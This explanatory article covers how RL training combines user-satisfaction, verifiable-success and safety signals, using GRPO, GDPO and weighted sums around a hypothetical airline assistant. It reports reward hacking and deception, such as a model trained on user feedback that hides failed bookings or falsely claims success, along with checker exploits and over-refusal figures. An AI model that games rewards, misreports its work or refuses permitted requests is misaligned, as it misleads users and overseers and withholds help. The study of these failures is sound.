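# Combining user satisfaction, verifiable task success and safety constraints in one training objective

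## The three signals and how training uses them

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes replies to prompts, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and the scores shape much of how the finished model behaves. Developers of public assistants rarely want those scores to reflect a single quality. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company updates ChatGPT, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers when it chooses signals. According to OpenAI, the relative weighting of those signals helps determine how the trained model behaves.

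A score that tracks only user satisfaction, task success or safety will miss failures in the other two. For example, a hypothetical travel assistant that books flights for an airline's customers could delight a customer with a booking that does not exist. It could find the right flight but annoy the customer by asking fifteen needless questions first. Or it could book the flight and please the customer, but break a safety rule by reading out another passenger's itinerary along the way.

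### What each signal measures

The satisfaction reward is a score for how much a user liked a reply, or is predicted to like it. Developers mostly have to rely on prediction, because few users leave ratings. They usually use a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments or reactions to score new replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one at Meta from the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, and the reward model estimates the chance that a given reply will.

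A satisfaction reward can pick up tone, patience and clarity, which no database records, but it carries no information about anything the user cannot observe. It can also penalize correct replies. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, since people seldom react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they left the problem to a separate safety reward.

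The success check is a test outside the model that shows whether the task was done. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, describe it as the other main source of reward, alongside the reward model. It can be a function that compares the answer with a known correct one or runs unit tests on a piece of code. A travel assistant could use the method from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested customer-service agents on simulated retail and airline tasks. Each task was written so that only one final state of the database could be correct, and the actual state was compared with it when the conversation ended. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses airline tasks from the benchmark's successor, which also checks the final database. Success is binary, and the database must match the expected one exactly.

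Such a check allows for any number of different conversations, and the agent's charm can't change the result. But it ignores how the agent got there. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no test of the end state leaves out efficiency and the quality of the interaction, so the assistant that asks fifteen needless questions passes. Yao and colleagues concede a more serious gap. An agent might process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against company policy, and still leave the database in the correct state. They say a pass may be necessary for a successful conversation but is not sufficient.

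The safety cost is a score for how far a reply breaks a safety rule, and lower is better. Confidentiality shows why it has to be a separate signal. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tested agents on simulated business tasks and found that, under a standard prompt, the share of requests for sensitive information that agents correctly refused was near zero for every model. Adding confidentiality guidelines to the prompt raised that share but lowered task completion. A rule against disclosure must also allow some disclosures, or the assistant could not read customers their own bookings. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) marks a disclosure as inappropriate if the task did not require the information or if the recipient was not authorized to receive it, and it judges task completion and helpfulness separately.

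A safety cost covers only the rules written into it, and pushing a model to follow one rule can lead it to break another. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents running on seven open-weight models knew of a private preference against working with a particular colleague. With no confidentiality instruction, 71% of the agents disclosed it, compared with 29% under an ordinary instruction and 1% under a strict one. The share of agents that avoided deception fell from 38% with no instruction to 20% with the ordinary one and 21% with the strict one, as more of them made false claims or misdirected the other party. The experiment varied instructions and involved no training, so it does not establish that a safety cost on disclosure would make a trained model less honest, but it is a good reason to measure honesty separately.

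### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. In each round of training, the policy writes several replies to each prompt in a batch. The replies differ because the policy draws them at random according to its probabilities. The reward models and checks then score the replies. For the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek sampled 16 replies to each of 32 questions, or 512 replies, at each of 10,400 steps.

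A raw score is a poor guide to what the policy should change. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard request and dismal on an easy one. Training methods therefore convert scores into advantages, which state how much better a reply did than some baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reply with the other replies to the same prompt. For reply i in a group with scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage is

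Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant for a later flight, the policy writes four replies, and the success check is the only signal. Only the first reply leaves the right booking in the database, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The deviations from the mean are 0.75 for the first reply and −0.25 for each of the others, and the standard deviation is √((0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4), or about 0.43. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +1.73 for the first reply and about −0.58 for each of the others. If two of the four replies had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, so a successful reply gets a larger advantage when fewer replies succeed.

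A reply's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. One of four bad replies still gets a positive advantage if it scores slightly higher than the rest. If all four receive the same score, every advantage is zero and, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes, the group contributes nothing to the update, however many of its replies were wrong.

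The update itself adjusts the policy's internal parameters so that replies with positive advantages become more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely. GRPO does this by maximizing, averaged over the group, the quantity

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β × drift

Here ρᵢ is the reply's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, so it starts at 1. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two products, moving ρᵢ beyond that range in the rewarded direction doesn't increase the objective. This keeps one batch of replies from changing the model too much.

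The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Drift here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a statistical distance between the probabilities the two models give to replies. The distance is zero when the probabilities match, and the coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for a given distance. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that without the penalty, a policy can degenerate into incoherent text that exploits a flaw in the reward function.

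The penalty's weight, β, varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training from human feedback, many projects that train models to reason using verifiable answers now omit the penalty entirely. Omitting the penalty is easier to defend when the reward comes from checking a mathematical answer than when part of it comes from a reward model's prediction of what users enjoy.

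### Why three scores have to become one

The RLHF Book reduces this family of methods to a product of two factors: the direction of change that would make a reply more likely, and a single number for how good the reply was. A positive number moves the policy in that direction, and a negative number moves it the opposite way. The product cannot take three separate scores. If one reply is brusque but books the right flight, and another is charming but fails to book it, the separate scores do not determine which the policy should produce more often. Someone has to put the scores on a common scale or decide which takes precedence.

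Developers combine the three signals in three main ways. A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a fixed number and adds the results, so a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on another. A safety floor is a limit on measured unsafe behavior that the policy must meet before anything else is maximized. Training can enforce the floor with a penalty whose weight increases while the policy violates it. A gate gives one reward only if another signal passes a threshold, for example rewarding user satisfaction only if the requested booking exists.

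Developers can put off the choice by using different prompts for different signals. In the final stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward formula is a plain sum, but each general query belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset and is scored by the matching reward model. Han and colleagues likewise paired each of their three reward models with its own set of prompts. Only one of those reward models then scores each reply, though all the updates still go into the same model. The travel assistant's prompts can't be separated this way, because any of its conversations may involve a booking to get right, a customer to satisfy and other people's data to protect.

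### Reward hacking

All of these methods take the scores as given, so they pass on any errors in them. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising during training while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. DeepSeek responded by confining preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. It had already ruled out learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it considered them susceptible to hacking in large training runs. At Meta, when the training of Han and colleagues put too much weight on predicted heart emojis, the chatbot began closing its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

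The case closest to the travel assistant comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a flight or other ticket. The booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, and the assistant learned during training to avoid mentioning it. It sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through, sometimes cast doubt on the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and sometimes carried on as if it had never tried to book.

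The experiment isolates the mechanism, but it provides little evidence about how often a commercial assistant would behave this way, because the users were simulated, the model was small, and user feedback was the main reward. Williams and colleagues attribute the behavior to imperfect feedback rather than to their training algorithm, and preliminary runs with a different algorithm gave similar results.

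### The travel assistant's scores

The imaginary assistant is built with the same weakness. Its success check is 1 if the database holds the right booking at the end of the conversation and 0 otherwise. Its satisfaction reward is the predicted chance that the customer will give a thumbs-up. Its safety cost is 1 if it discloses another customer's data and 0 otherwise, and at first no check covers false claims.

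Suppose the booking system returns an error and the assistant cannot complete the booking. The assistant can report the failure or falsely tell the customer that the flight is booked. The satisfaction figures below are invented, but their order follows the simulated users' feedback.

| Signal | Honest report of the failure | False claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Success check | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfaction reward | 0.2 | 0.9 |
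| Safety cost | 0 | 0 |

Neither reply produces a booking and neither discloses anyone's data. Only the satisfaction reward tells the two apart, and it favors the lie.

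## Building and checking each signal

Developers have to choose which user behavior a satisfaction reward predicts. The travel assistant's reward predicts a thumbs-up, but it could instead predict the customer's next message or whether the customer comes back to plan another trip.

| What the user does | How common | How clear | How delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a heart or thumb | Rare | Plainly positive or negative, but sometimes about the whole conversation | Often comes at the end of the conversation |
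| Writes a follow-up message | Common in long conversations | Needs interpretation | Arrives with the next message |
| Keeps or undoes an edit | Common, but only where the assistant changes a document or code | Users may keep an error they haven't noticed | Minutes to days |
| Returns later | Known for every user | Hard to trace to any one reply | Days or weeks |

### Reading follow-up messages

Follow-up messages contain the most detail. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled user messages in just over a hundred real conversations. In those from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback on the previous reply, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. Most of this feedback was negative. Labeling it automatically is hard, though. GPT-4o-mini was only 55% accurate at sorting messages into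 positive, negative and no feedback.

Users sometimes complain about good responses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe still answered the question. They had a model judge whether each complaint would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% did. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) addresses the same problem by having a model label each reply that software engineers give a coding assistant as positive or negative. The model also records its confidence, the reason for any complaint and whether the user is being fair. A restated request counts as a rejection of the first attempt.

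Having a model choose the better reply without user feedback is simpler, but it can discard what users know. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise replies with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the stronger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without. When only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, a model judge chose that revision just 34% of the time. The 34% figure is uncertain because a model also decided which revisions had worked, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human. On replies the researchers had deliberately corrupted, where that agreement was high, the judge still chose the corrected version only 55% of the time. It tended to favor stylistic changes over substantive ones.

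### How Meta predicts a heart

Han and colleagues chose heart reactions after comparing how well several signals tracked retention, which they defined as being active 8 to 14 days after a user's first day. They controlled for factors such as the number of prompts sent on the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 1.08 times the odds of retention, compared with 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. These associations are modest. An odds ratio of 1.08 is the difference between a 50% and a 51.9% chance of staying. They are also correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back.

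Only about 1 in 1,000 messages has a heart, so Meta oversampled them, assembling a million examples of which 10% had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation history, the latest prompt, the reply and a label of 1 or 0. Meta trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label.

Enriching the data with hearts raises the odds of a heart from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. If the predictor is accurate on the enriched data, a reply it scores at 0.5 has only about a 0.9% chance of getting a heart in live traffic. The order of the replies stays the same, but the size of the scores depends partly on how Meta assembled the data, which matters once someone adds the scores to another reward.

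Meta tested the predictor on 5,000 later conversations. It would score a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Meta then averaged the predicted scores for each of ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, over the same 10,000 prompts. Those averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests.

Both results are weaker evidence about training than they seem. The 0.95 comes from comparing averages over thousands of replies, where individual errors largely cancel, but training acts on individual replies. The 85% comes from comparing replies from different conversations. Hearts are more common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a predictor can do well partly by recognizing the topic. That doesn't help in GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt.

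Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on separate conversations can rank replies to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of paired replies and randomly kept one reply from each pair. Accuracy at picking the better reply fell by only 3% compared with training on the full pairs. But because the choice was random, topic could not predict the label as it can in heart data, so the test left out that shortcut.

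*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later Meta project, found this kind of shortcut. Its predictors of thumbs-up and continued chatting learned to respond to the type of conversation and the mood of earlier turns. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up predictor favored long answers over questions. A travel assistant trained this way might guess which of two nearby airports a customer wants instead of asking. *CharacterFlywheel* judged such predictors unsuitable for direct optimization and used them only as extra scores when ranking sampled replies. Han and colleagues did train on their predictor, but they noted that it was poor at separating factual from non-factual replies and probably useful only for tone and style.

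### Refusals in satisfaction data

The heart predictor's bias against valid refusals comes from the users, so more data of the same kind won't remove it. Meta's unsuccessful filter relied on a lightweight safety classifier, and the team then left most of the data unfiltered, partly to avoid introducing new biases. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from real conversations, reports more success with a larger model. That model is prompted to judge first whether the assistant refused and then whether the request was harmful, which separates justified refusals from mistaken ones. Finding those examples doesn't by itself remove the bias, and because the two projects used different data, it is unclear whether a stronger classifier would have made Meta's filter work.

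*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured how much refusals drive users away. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts, so old chat logs can serve as a natural experiment. For about half of the deployed models that the method could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance that the user engaged again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The rest showed no clear effect. Liu and colleagues found that refusals were about equally common before positive feedback, before negative feedback and in random turns. Both findings can be true, because a user who leaves writes no feedback.

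How the assistant refuses also matters. The user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that participants reacted most negatively to outright refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. How the assistant responded explained far more of their ethical judgments than the intent behind the request did. A satisfaction reward could therefore teach an assistant to refuse more gently, which would be welcome, or to hand over part of what it should withhold.

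### When the success check is wrong

A success check can accept a failed task (a false pass) or reject a completed one (a false failure). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors and found that the type of error depends on what the check examines and who built it.

Exact checks mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On one math benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Software tests tend to accept wrong solutions, because they cover only the cases their authors thought of. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. When a language model wrote tests to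 fill such gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

The check on the travel assistant's bookings could be too strict or too loose. If it requires one exact database state, it will fail the assistant for booking a different but equally suitable flight. It will pass a booking for the wrong day if it requires only that some booking exists under the customer's name.

A check that looks accurate on a strong policy's work can still give a weak policy many of its rewards for failures. Suppose the check passes 5% of wrong bookings and every correct one, and the policy succeeds 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, all 100 correct bookings pass, and so do 45 of the 900 wrong ones. The policy is rewarded 145 times, and 31% of those rewards are for wrong bookings. If the policy succeeded 90% of the time, only 5 of its 905 rewards, or 0.6%, would be for wrong bookings.

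Whether the 45 false passes do much harm depends on what they have in common. If they fall at random, any given wrong booking passes one time in twenty and a correct one always passes, so correct bookings still earn more on average. Gupta and Joshi express the remaining difference as

J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate

which is 0.95 here. In theory, random errors slow learning while J is positive and stop it when J reaches zero. In one experiment, a Qwen model scored 72% on a math benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4, so the formula is no guarantee.

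Now suppose all 45 false passes come from the same trick, such as placing a temporary hold that the check counts as a booking. J is still 0.95, but the trick works every time and the policy can learn it. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, created this situation in arithmetic tasks by making the checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

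Training logs won't reliably expose such a trick. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers generally can't detect wrongly accepted replies from what they observe during training, and it uses additional audits of correctness to correct the training. False failures are easier to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a second checker review some of the rejected answers, then adjusts the training for the estimated error rate.

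The verifier also needs to be audited again as the model improves. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi's review, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. The review found no training studies of verifier error in agents that carry out long tasks with tools, so the evidence for a system like the travel assistant comes from audits and from neighboring fields such as math and code.

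Some questions, such as whether Lisbon is pleasant in March, have no answer that can be checked. The Chinese developer StepFun separates these from checkable tasks before training, according to its *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026). A model verifies each candidate prompt four times, and the prompt goes into the checkable set only if all four verdicts agree. For open-ended prompts, a reward model compares each reply with one from a stronger model. Specific faults incur penalties, such as a reward of zero for a fabricated link.

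Other developers have a model grade replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria, which adds the risk that the list is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which training used a strong judge, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% of prompts.

### What checks and reward models fail to teach

Comparisons of the two kinds of reward usually change the prompts too, so it is hard to tell whether the reward or the prompts caused a difference. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately, training copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each with the same method. The table gives scores in percent on two math tests, a programming test and AlpacaEval, in which a model judges open-ended replies.

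| Training | MATH500 | AIME (hardest math) | MBPP (code) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Answer check, math prompts | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Reward model, math prompts | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Reward model, chat prompts | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

Training with the answer check produced a model that was worse at conversation than training with the reward model did. More checkable data didn't help, as an existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training with the reward model worked nearly as well as the answer check for ordinary math, even though the reward model was never given correct answers, but it worked less well for the hardest problems and some code. Changing the reward without adding open-ended prompts made little difference to conversation, as the two math rows show. With a second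 judge model, the gap on AlpacaEval was smaller but the ranking was the same.

The result is encouraging for reward models in general, but it doesn't carry over to a predictor of hearts or thumbs. Yin and colleagues used a reward model trained on a large collection of preference comparisons, and they suggest that it may encode some aspects of correctness. Their tasks also called for only a single reply. A reward model that is given only the conversation cannot verify whether a booking exists, however well it scores prose.

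### Scoring safety

A safety cost can come from a learned model or from a yes/no rule. Meta trained its safety model on expert annotators' comparisons of replies to adversarial prompts. A learned model can score degrees of harm and may catch indirect disclosures that no rule covers, such as telling a customer that a colleague is on the same flight. But it makes mistakes, as any reward model does, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

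*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a rule instead. A program looks for stock refusal phrases in the answer and compares the result with a label that marks the prompt as harmful or benign. Refusing a harmful prompt earns a reward, and refusing a benign one incurs an equal penalty. The rule is easy to audit, but it depends on accurate labels. At an airline, the wording of a request may not be enough to determine the label. "Read me Ms. Chen's itinerary" is a proper request from Ms. Chen but an improper one from a stranger, so the travel assistant's rule would have to look up who is asking.

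A refusal discloses no data, so it receives no safety penalty. If 5 of 100 customers ask for someone else's data and the assistant refuses all 100, it gets a perfect safety score while turning away 95 people for no reason. Needless refusals therefore need a separate measure, using requests the assistant should fulfill.

A safety score alone can hide a drop in how well a model handles harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested a small Qwen model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. An earlier safety method cut the jailbreak success rate on one benchmark from 31.6% to 9.4%, but the share of harmless requests that the model handled properly fell from 88.9% to 74.9%. With AlphaAlign, the figures were 6.4% and 91.3%.

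Developers can also train against needless refusals directly. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a score from a helpfulness reward model with one from a judge that decides whether the reply is a refusal. It also includes a 1-to-5 scale for the severity of a refusal, since a hedged answer is less of a problem for the user than a flat refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to decline unanswerable questions. In a test without a penalty for declining answerable ones, false refusals rose substantially and accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply.

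### Checks before combining the scores

Before combining the scores, a developer can compute all of them on the same set of policy replies, with several replies per prompt, and check how they correlate. Han and colleagues found that heart scores correlated positively with helpfulness scores and negatively with safety scores. Adding two scores that rise and fall together largely counts the same quality twice, while the weights on two conflicting scores determine which one training favors.

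The correlations should be computed within each prompt, because GRPO compares replies to the same prompt. Across all prompts, satisfaction and success may appear strongly correlated simply because easy requests go well and leave customers happy. But among replies to a single difficult request, customers may be most satisfied with one that hides a problem.

Length and tone need a separate test. The heart predictor's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with reply length, but its high-scoring replies were often warm farewells. A developer can rewrite a reply to be longer or more cheerful without changing the facts, then measure how much the score changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 43% of the reward gained by training against a grader of reasoning steps disappeared once the replies were rephrased. Developers should also test model-based graders on empty replies and stock openings.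 In one set of tests, single symbols and generic opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B as a judge about 81% of the time on average.

An average over all prompts can also hide a signal's failure on one type of request. The math checkers in the review recognized 86% to 93% of correct answers on math questions but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. For the travel assistant, a developer could list the main types of request and ask what each signal can distinguish for each type.

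| Request | Success check | Satisfaction reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a flight | Separates right bookings from wrong ones | Adds tone and patience | Usually zero for every reply |
| Ask whether a city is pleasant in March | None | Ranks the replies | Usually zero for every reply |
| Ask for one's own itinerary | Passes an answer and a refusal, since neither changes the database | Favors the answer | Zero for both |
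| Ask for another passenger's itinerary | Passes disclosure and refusal alike | Probably favors disclosure | Favors refusal |

Satisfaction is the only one of the three scores that penalizes needlessly refusing to show a customer their own itinerary. But customers also prefer an answer when they ask for another passenger's itinerary, so satisfaction then rewards a privacy breach that only the safety cost penalizes.

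## Adding the signals with weights

The simplest way to settle such conflicts is a weighted sum. For a single reply, the combined reward is

R = w₁ × success + w₂ × satisfaction − w₃ × safety cost

Suppose the travel assistant's developer sets w₁ to 1, w₂ to 0.5 and w₃ to 2. A customer asks for a later flight, and the policy writes four replies, whose satisfaction scores are invented for this example.

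| Reply | Success | Satisfaction | Safety cost | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books the right flight, curtly | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Books the right flight warmly, but reads out another passenger's itinerary | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.60 |
| Books nothing and claims success | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Books nothing and admits it | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |

### Weights as exchange rates

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares weights to prices. A mining company can value its output by multiplying the kilos of each mineral by its price per kilo and adding the results. Dividing one price by another gives an exchange rate, and the same works for weights. Here w₁/w₂ is 2, so a completed booking is worth two units of satisfaction. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, so even the highest score can't make up for a missing booking. A disclosure cancels out two bookings (w₃/w₁ = 2) or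 four units of satisfaction (w₃/w₂ = 4).

The rates depend on the units. If the satisfaction model scored replies from 0 to 10, the same w₂ would make satisfaction count ten times as much. The same problem can arise with Meta's heart predictor, whose scores run far above the real chance of a heart. A rise in score from 0.1 to 0.5 would correspond to a rise of only about 0.8 percentage points in that chance, so a weight chosen for real chances would make the predictor count about 50 times too much.

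Training raises the average reward, so the same rates apply to averages over many conversations. A policy that discloses someone's data in one conversation out of 100 loses 0.02 on average. If it also raises average satisfaction by 0.05, it gains 0.025, for a net increase of 0.005. A larger w₃ increases the penalty for a disclosure, but enough satisfaction or enough bookings can still outweigh it.

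Some rankings don't depend on the weights. The false claim of success scores higher than the honest admission at every positive w₂. To reverse that order, the developer would need to add a signal that detects false claims.

Working out the trade-offs that weights imply can also expose a bad choice before training starts. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve math problems, scoring each solution 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With their accuracy-focused weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a correct solution that is long and unclear scores the same as a wrong one that is short and clear. With equal weights, the wrong solution scores twice as high.

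The weights made almost no difference to accuracy. Under GRPO, accuracy was 83.2% with both accuracy-focused and equal weights, and 83.7% with weights that favored conciseness and clarity, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run. This is probably because the model could usually be correct, brief and clear at once, and the weights matter only when the signals conflict.

### Scoring every reply or splitting the prompts

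These exchange rates apply only when every reply receives all the scores. DeepSeek and Meta instead used different reward models for different sets of prompts, so a weight has a different meaning in their setups.

If the developer scores booking requests on success alone, the curt booking and the booking with the disclosure both get a reward of 1, so training doesn't favor either one. It also doesn't favor a warm reply over a curt one.

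Multiplying a reward by a weight also has no effect here. If the developer makes the satisfaction reward ten times as large on chat prompts, each group's mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so GRPO's advantages stay the same. To give satisfaction more influence, the developer can raise its share of the training prompts, for instance from 25 to 40 of every 100, or multiply its advantages by a weight after normalization.

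Splitting the prompts lets each grader judge only the kind of request it suits. The signals still conflict, though. Training on chat prompts may make the assistant warmer when it handles bookings, but also more willing to hide a failed one. No explicit weight sets the balance between these effects, so the developer learns what it is only by testing the trained model.

### What GRPO loses after adding

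When the developer scores every reply on all the signals, GRPO normalizes the weighted totals within the group as it would a single score. The four totals in the flight example have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.65. The curt booking gets an advantage of +1.41, and the booking with the disclosure gets −1.37. The false claim gets +0.25 and the admission gets −0.29, so this update makes lying about a failed booking slightly more likely.

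Adding the rewards before computing advantages discards information about how much each reward contributed to the total. In *BalCapRL*, an Apple project on image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that if the other replies in the group stay fixed, a reply's advantage depends only on the sum of its rewards. This holds for both continuous and yes-or-no scores.

Treating two replies with equal totals as equally good is right for a developer who really accepts two units of satisfaction for one booking. Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different loss. *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), demonstrates it with a small example. A policy writes two replies to a prompt, and each reply can earn two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, so its total is 0, 1 or 2.

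If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the deviations are −0.5 and +0.5. If the totals are 0 and 2, the deviations are −1 and +1, twice as large. But the standard deviation is also twice as large, so the division cancels the difference. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same result again. In all three cases the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. (Liu and colleagues use the version of the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of replies. The version used earlier for the travel assistant would give −1 and +1 in all three cases.)

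A reply that earns both rewards therefore gets no more credit than a reply that earns only one, when the competing reply earns neither. Liu and colleagues argue that earning both should produce a stronger update.

### Normalizing each reward first

Their alternative is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
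2. Multiply each normalized reward by its weight.
3. Add the results to get one number per reply.
4. Subtract the mean of these numbers over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation.

In symbols, reply j receives

Aⱼ = w₁A₁ⱼ + w₂A₂ⱼ + … + wₙAₙⱼ

before the batch step, where Aₖⱼ is its normalized score on reward k. For the safety cost, the sign is negative. The batch step keeps the size of the updates steady when a developer adds more rewards. Without it, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

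The table shows the better reply's advantages in the two-reply example, with equal weights and before the batch step. The other reply gets the same number with a minus sign.

| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

GDPO does not always distinguish replies that earn different rewards. If one of two replies earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second, the normalized scores cancel and both replies get zero, as they do under GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would distinguish the replies in a similar case, where two replies earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, but the scores cancel there too unless the rewards have different weights.

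GDPO also changes what the weights mean. They are no longer prices per unit of each signal but prices per standard deviation, and the standard deviation differs from group to group. In the flight example, success has a standard deviation of 0.5 and satisfaction one of 0.29. The exchange rate between them becomes

(1 / 0.5) / (0.5 / 0.29) ≈ 1.1

A booking is now worth about 1.1 units of satisfaction instead of 2, and a disclosure subtracts about 2.6 instead of 4. Before the batch step, the advantages are +1.85 for the curt booking, −2.07 for the booking with the disclosure, +0.72 for the false claim and −0.50 for the admission. The order is the same as under GRPO, but the false claim is closer to the curt booking. A developer who chose the weights as exchange rates per unit would need to choose them again for GDPO.

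The rates can change much more when the scores for one signal barely differ. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one reward varies only through random noise of ±0.05. Normalization scales the noise up to ±1.41, almost as large as the ±1.73 from a real difference on the other reward, and two replies swap places in the ranking. If all four replies to a customer were about equally pleasant, GDPO would magnify the satisfaction model's tiny errors in the same way.

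### Evidence from tool calling

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must choose the right software function and fill in its parameters. This is fairly close to what a booking assistant does. They trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four replies per question. One reward was 1 if the output had the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3, based on how well the function names, parameter names and values matched the correct ones. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark, and averaged each result over five training runs.

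| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
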